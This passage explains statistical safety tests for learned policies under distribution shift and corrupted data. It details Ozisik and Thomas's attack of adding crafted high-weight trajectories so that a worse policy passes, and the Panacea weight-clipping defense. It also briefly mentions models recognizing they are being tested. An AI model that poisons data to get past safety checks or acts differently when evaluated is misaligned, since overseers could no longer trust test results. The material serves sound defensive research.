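Sometimes no single attribute explains the change. Giguere's example is an image classifier that receives pictures from a different make of camera. For such cases he lets the user limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old distribution P and the new one Q:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) ln(Q(z)/P(z)), summing over possible data points z.

It is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as Q puts more weight on cases that were rare under P. If the divergence is at most ε, a known result limits the new average of any outcome h:

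E[h(Z′)] ≤ E[h(Z)] + min over c > 0 of (ε + ln E[exp(c(h(Z) − E[h(Z)]))]) / c.

For a yes-or-no outcome with an old rate of p, the right-hand side is the largest rate q that satisfies

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ε.

The true p is unknown, so Giguere takes the worst case over every distribution that the ordinary confidence bound allows. For a rate, this means using its upper bound in place of p. The result still holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

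Few users could say what value of ε suits their application, so Giguere lets them state the largest factor λ by which any event may become more likely. If Q(z) ≤ λP(z) for every z, the logarithm in the definition of KL(Q‖P) is at most ln λ. Its average under Q is KL(Q‖P), so KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln λ. One passage of the dissertation swaps P and Q, giving P ≤ λQ. With λ = 1.2, that version would let the probability of an event rise from one in a million to one in six.

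This conversion is valid but can be very loose. In the running example, the exact upper bound on p_new is 3.84%. If no event can become more than 1.2 times as likely, the new rate is at most 1.2 × 3.84%, or 4.6%. Converting the factor to a divergence limit of ln 1.2 ≈ 0.182 gives a bound of about 20%, because that limit also allows distributions in which the rate is five times as high. If a user can state a factor, it is better to apply it directly to the rate.

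Giguere used λ = 1.2 in a second set of experiments on the student records, with three definitions of fairness and no information about race. For each returned model, he searched for the worst reweighting of individual students within that factor. Under it, models from the standard algorithms again became unfair, while those from the new algorithms stayed within the fairness limits.

The best possible accuracy was nearly the same with and without shift in all but one experiment, yet the new algorithms' models fell well short of it. Giguere attributes the shortfall to limited data. The loose conversion from λ probably contributed too, and more data would not tighten it.

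### Changes that neither method covers

Both methods depend on an assumption about the future that the old data cannot confirm. Reweighting by age group fails if children at the new clinic eat different meals from the simulated ones. A divergence limit fails if the policy encounters something that had zero probability in the old data, such as a new sensor fault, because the divergence is then infinite. Reweighting also cannot correct for the shift that occurs when a model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions readers to weigh a lack of observed failures against its findings on evaluation awareness.

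*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) places Giguere's method among those that assume some knowledge of the target population and notes that it works with any procedure for training the classifier. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives limits on how much a model's unfairness can grow when the distribution changes by a bounded amount.

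Taturyan and colleagues aim for models that don't require a forecast of the group mix. If a model gives positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, its overall rate is the same for every mix, so demographic parity is equivalent to stability under a changing mix. They train combinations of reweighted classifiers to approximately achieve demographic parity. Like reweighting, this protects only against changes in the groups' shares.

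### A few bad records

Records can also be wrong. A sensor may fail, a clerk may enter the wrong dose, or someone may alter a log to get a policy approved. If k of n yes-or-no outcomes may be wrong, the sample rate can be off by at most k/n. The combining function multiplies this error, like any other, by its slope in that base variable.

In the running example, suppose that up to 10 of the 2,000 runs for each controller are wrong. Each rate can be off by 0.005, so the estimate of g can be off by

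0.005 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0095.

The delta method, which uses a bell-curve approximation for g itself, gave an upper bound of about −0.005. With correct records, the bound could have been as high as about +0.004, so a developer who cannot rule out 10 bad runs in each set should not certify the controller.

Unlike sampling error, this error does not shrink as the data grow if the share of bad records stays the same. With 0.5% of records wrong, g can still be off by 0.0095 after 2 million runs. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) proves a similar limit for learning. If an adversary who knows the data and the algorithm can change a fraction ε of the data, the learner can at best guarantee a policy that falls short of the best one by order ε, even with infinite data. This is because the adversary can make the data from two slightly different environments look alike.

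Small groups are more vulnerable, since 10 bad records among 100 children's runs can move the children's rate by 10 percentage points.

A developer can check a random sample of records to put an upper bound on k. If all 300 records sampled from a set of 2,000 are correct, then with 95% confidence at most 18 of the 2,000 are wrong. That bound is too loose here, because 18 bad records in each set could move g by 0.017, more than the estimated margin of 0.015. The check also misses fabricated records that look genuine.

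### α-security

Corruption does far more damage to importance sampling, where one record can have a weight in the thousands. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) measured this damage in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They studied safety tests that compare a policy's average score, which lies between 0 and 1, with the behavior policy's. Higher scores are better, so a policy passes if the lower bound on its average score is at least J_b, the behavior policy's average, which they assume is known.

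An attacker adds k invented trajectories to a log of n real ones so that a policy worse than the behavior policy will pass the test. The attacker knows the log, both policies and the details of the test. The test is α-secure if, whatever trajectories the attacker adds, raising the threshold from J_b to J_b + α keeps the worse policy's probability of passing below δ. α is the extra margin that offsets the attack, so a smaller α means a more robust test.

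The best attack is to add k copies of a trajectory with a score of 1 and the largest possible weight, i*. To build it, the attacker finds the state and action with the highest ratio of probabilities under the two policies and repeats them at every step. With ordinary importance sampling and Hoeffding's inequality, the test is α-secure for any α of at least

i* × [√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))) + k/(n + k)].

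The last term in the brackets is the share of invented trajectories. The two square roots account for the margin shrinking slightly as the sample grows. In the earlier coin-toss example with 20 steps, i* is about 3,325. With n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, a single invented trajectory could raise the lower bound by about 2.25, although no true average can be above 1.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, so its estimate never exceeds 1, but one trajectory can still dominate it. Suppose the 1,500 real trajectories have a total weight of 1,500 and a weighted average score of 0.15. After one invented trajectory with a weight of 3,325 and a score of 1, the estimate is

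(1,500 × 0.15 + 3,325) / (1,500 + 3,325) ≈ 0.74.

Because Hoeffding's inequality does not strictly apply to this estimate, Ozisik and Thomas define a weaker property, quasi-α-security. It requires that the attack not make the policy more likely to pass at the raised threshold than it was to pass at the original threshold on clean data.

### How many invented trajectories it takes

Ozisik and Thomas tested the attack on a 3 × 3 grid world and a simulated diabetes patient, with logs of 1,500 trajectories. In each task they chose a policy with a lower average score than the behavior policy (0.728 versus 0.797 in the grid world, and 0.145 versus 0.218 in the diabetes task). They averaged the lower bounds over 750 trials.

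With weighted importance sampling, adding one invented trajectory to the log was enough for the worse policy to pass in both tasks. With ordinary importance sampling, 49 were needed, or 3.2% of the enlarged log. The probability of passing jumped from about 0% to about 100% at these points. Ozisik and Thomas compare 49 trajectories to a morning's data from an insulin pump with the wrong settings.

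As they point out, the higher number does not make ordinary importance sampling the more robust method. When i* is enormous, the invented trajectories add i* × k/(n + k) to the estimate, Hoeffding's margin subtracts i* × √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))), and the other terms are negligible. With n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the added amount first exceeds the margin at k = 49, whichever policies the developer compares. On clean data, the same margin would have made the test reject every policy, good or bad.

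### Panacea

Ozisik and Thomas's remedy, Panacea, clips the weights at a maximum value c. The user supplies k, an upper limit on the number of corrupted trajectories, and α, the largest increase in the bound they will accept. Panacea then chooses c so that k invented trajectories cannot raise the bound by more than α. For ordinary importance sampling, c is α divided by the bracket in the formula above. With n = 1,500, k = 10 and α = 0.1, c is about 15. The attacker's best attack stays the same even if they know the developer uses Panacea.

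As in the mountain car example, clipping keeps a lower bound valid for ordinary importance sampling. To restore the original error probability δ under attack, the developer must also raise the threshold by α. If more than k trajectories are corrupted, the guarantee no longer holds.

The table shows how many invented trajectories it took for the worse policy to pass at the original threshold, where "none" means that no number up to 150 was enough. Panacea received the correct k each time.

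| Estimate | Panacea's α | Diabetes | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not used | 49 | 49 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 49 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 53 | 55 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | None | None |
| Weighted | Not used | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted | 1 | 1 | None |
| Weighted | 0.5 | 65 | None |
| Weighted | 0.01 | 65 | None |

The weighted estimate's improvement from 1 to 65 is less useful than it looks. Under the paper's formula, any α of 0.5 or less puts c at or below the smallest possible weight. Every weight is then equal, and the estimate is the behavior policy's average score, whatever policy is being evaluated. This explains why α = 0.5 and α = 0.01 give the same result. A test like this resists the attack because its estimate doesn't depend on the policy being evaluated, so a better policy would almost never pass it on clean data.

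Panacea is more useful with ordinary importance sampling, but it still needs a lot of data. In the example with c ≈ 15, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.47, so to have a good chance of passing at the raised threshold, a policy would need an average score at least about 0.57 (0.47 + 0.1) higher than the behavior policy's. The experiments tested whether a bad policy passed but didn't measure how often a good one still did.

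### Objections and later work

The four reviewers whose reports NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper agreed that the problem matters, but two thought the scope was narrow. One objected that the paper uses the attack to represent ordinary data errors without evidence of how much milder those errors are. Ordinary errors will rarely be copies of the worst possible trajectory, but a single clerical error can have a large weight. If a log wrongly records a dose that the behavior policy chooses once in 1,000 times and the evaluation policy chooses half the time, that run has a weight of 500.

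Another reviewer doubted whether users could give a realistic limit on the number of corrupted trajectories. Ozisik and Thomas suggest basing the limit on known error rates of the software that processes the data, which would cover accidental corruption but not attacks.

A third reviewer asked why the paper did not cover attacks on the data used to choose the policy. Such an attack can make bad candidates more common, but if the safety data are clean, the safety test still limits the chance that any given bad candidate passes. The reviewer also asked what an α of 1 or more means when all scores lie between 0 and 1. It means the test offers no protection, which is the paper's finding for most unclipped tests.

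Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, found the same weakness outside Seldonian tests. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each data point affects a result, to find the small changes to a data set that cause the largest errors. Many existing off-policy evaluation methods gave badly wrong estimates after such changes, and they called for methods that withstand them.

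Other work protects the training of a policy. *COPA* (2022) certifies policies learned from logged data against poisoning of that data. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to tell a small set of vetted trajectories from the rest of the log, then gives more weight to trajectories that resemble the vetted ones. It requires no information about how the data were corrupted. On standard benchmarks with partly corrupted data, its policies outperformed those of several other methods. A developer could use such a method to find a candidate, but the safety test would still need clean data or a limit on k.
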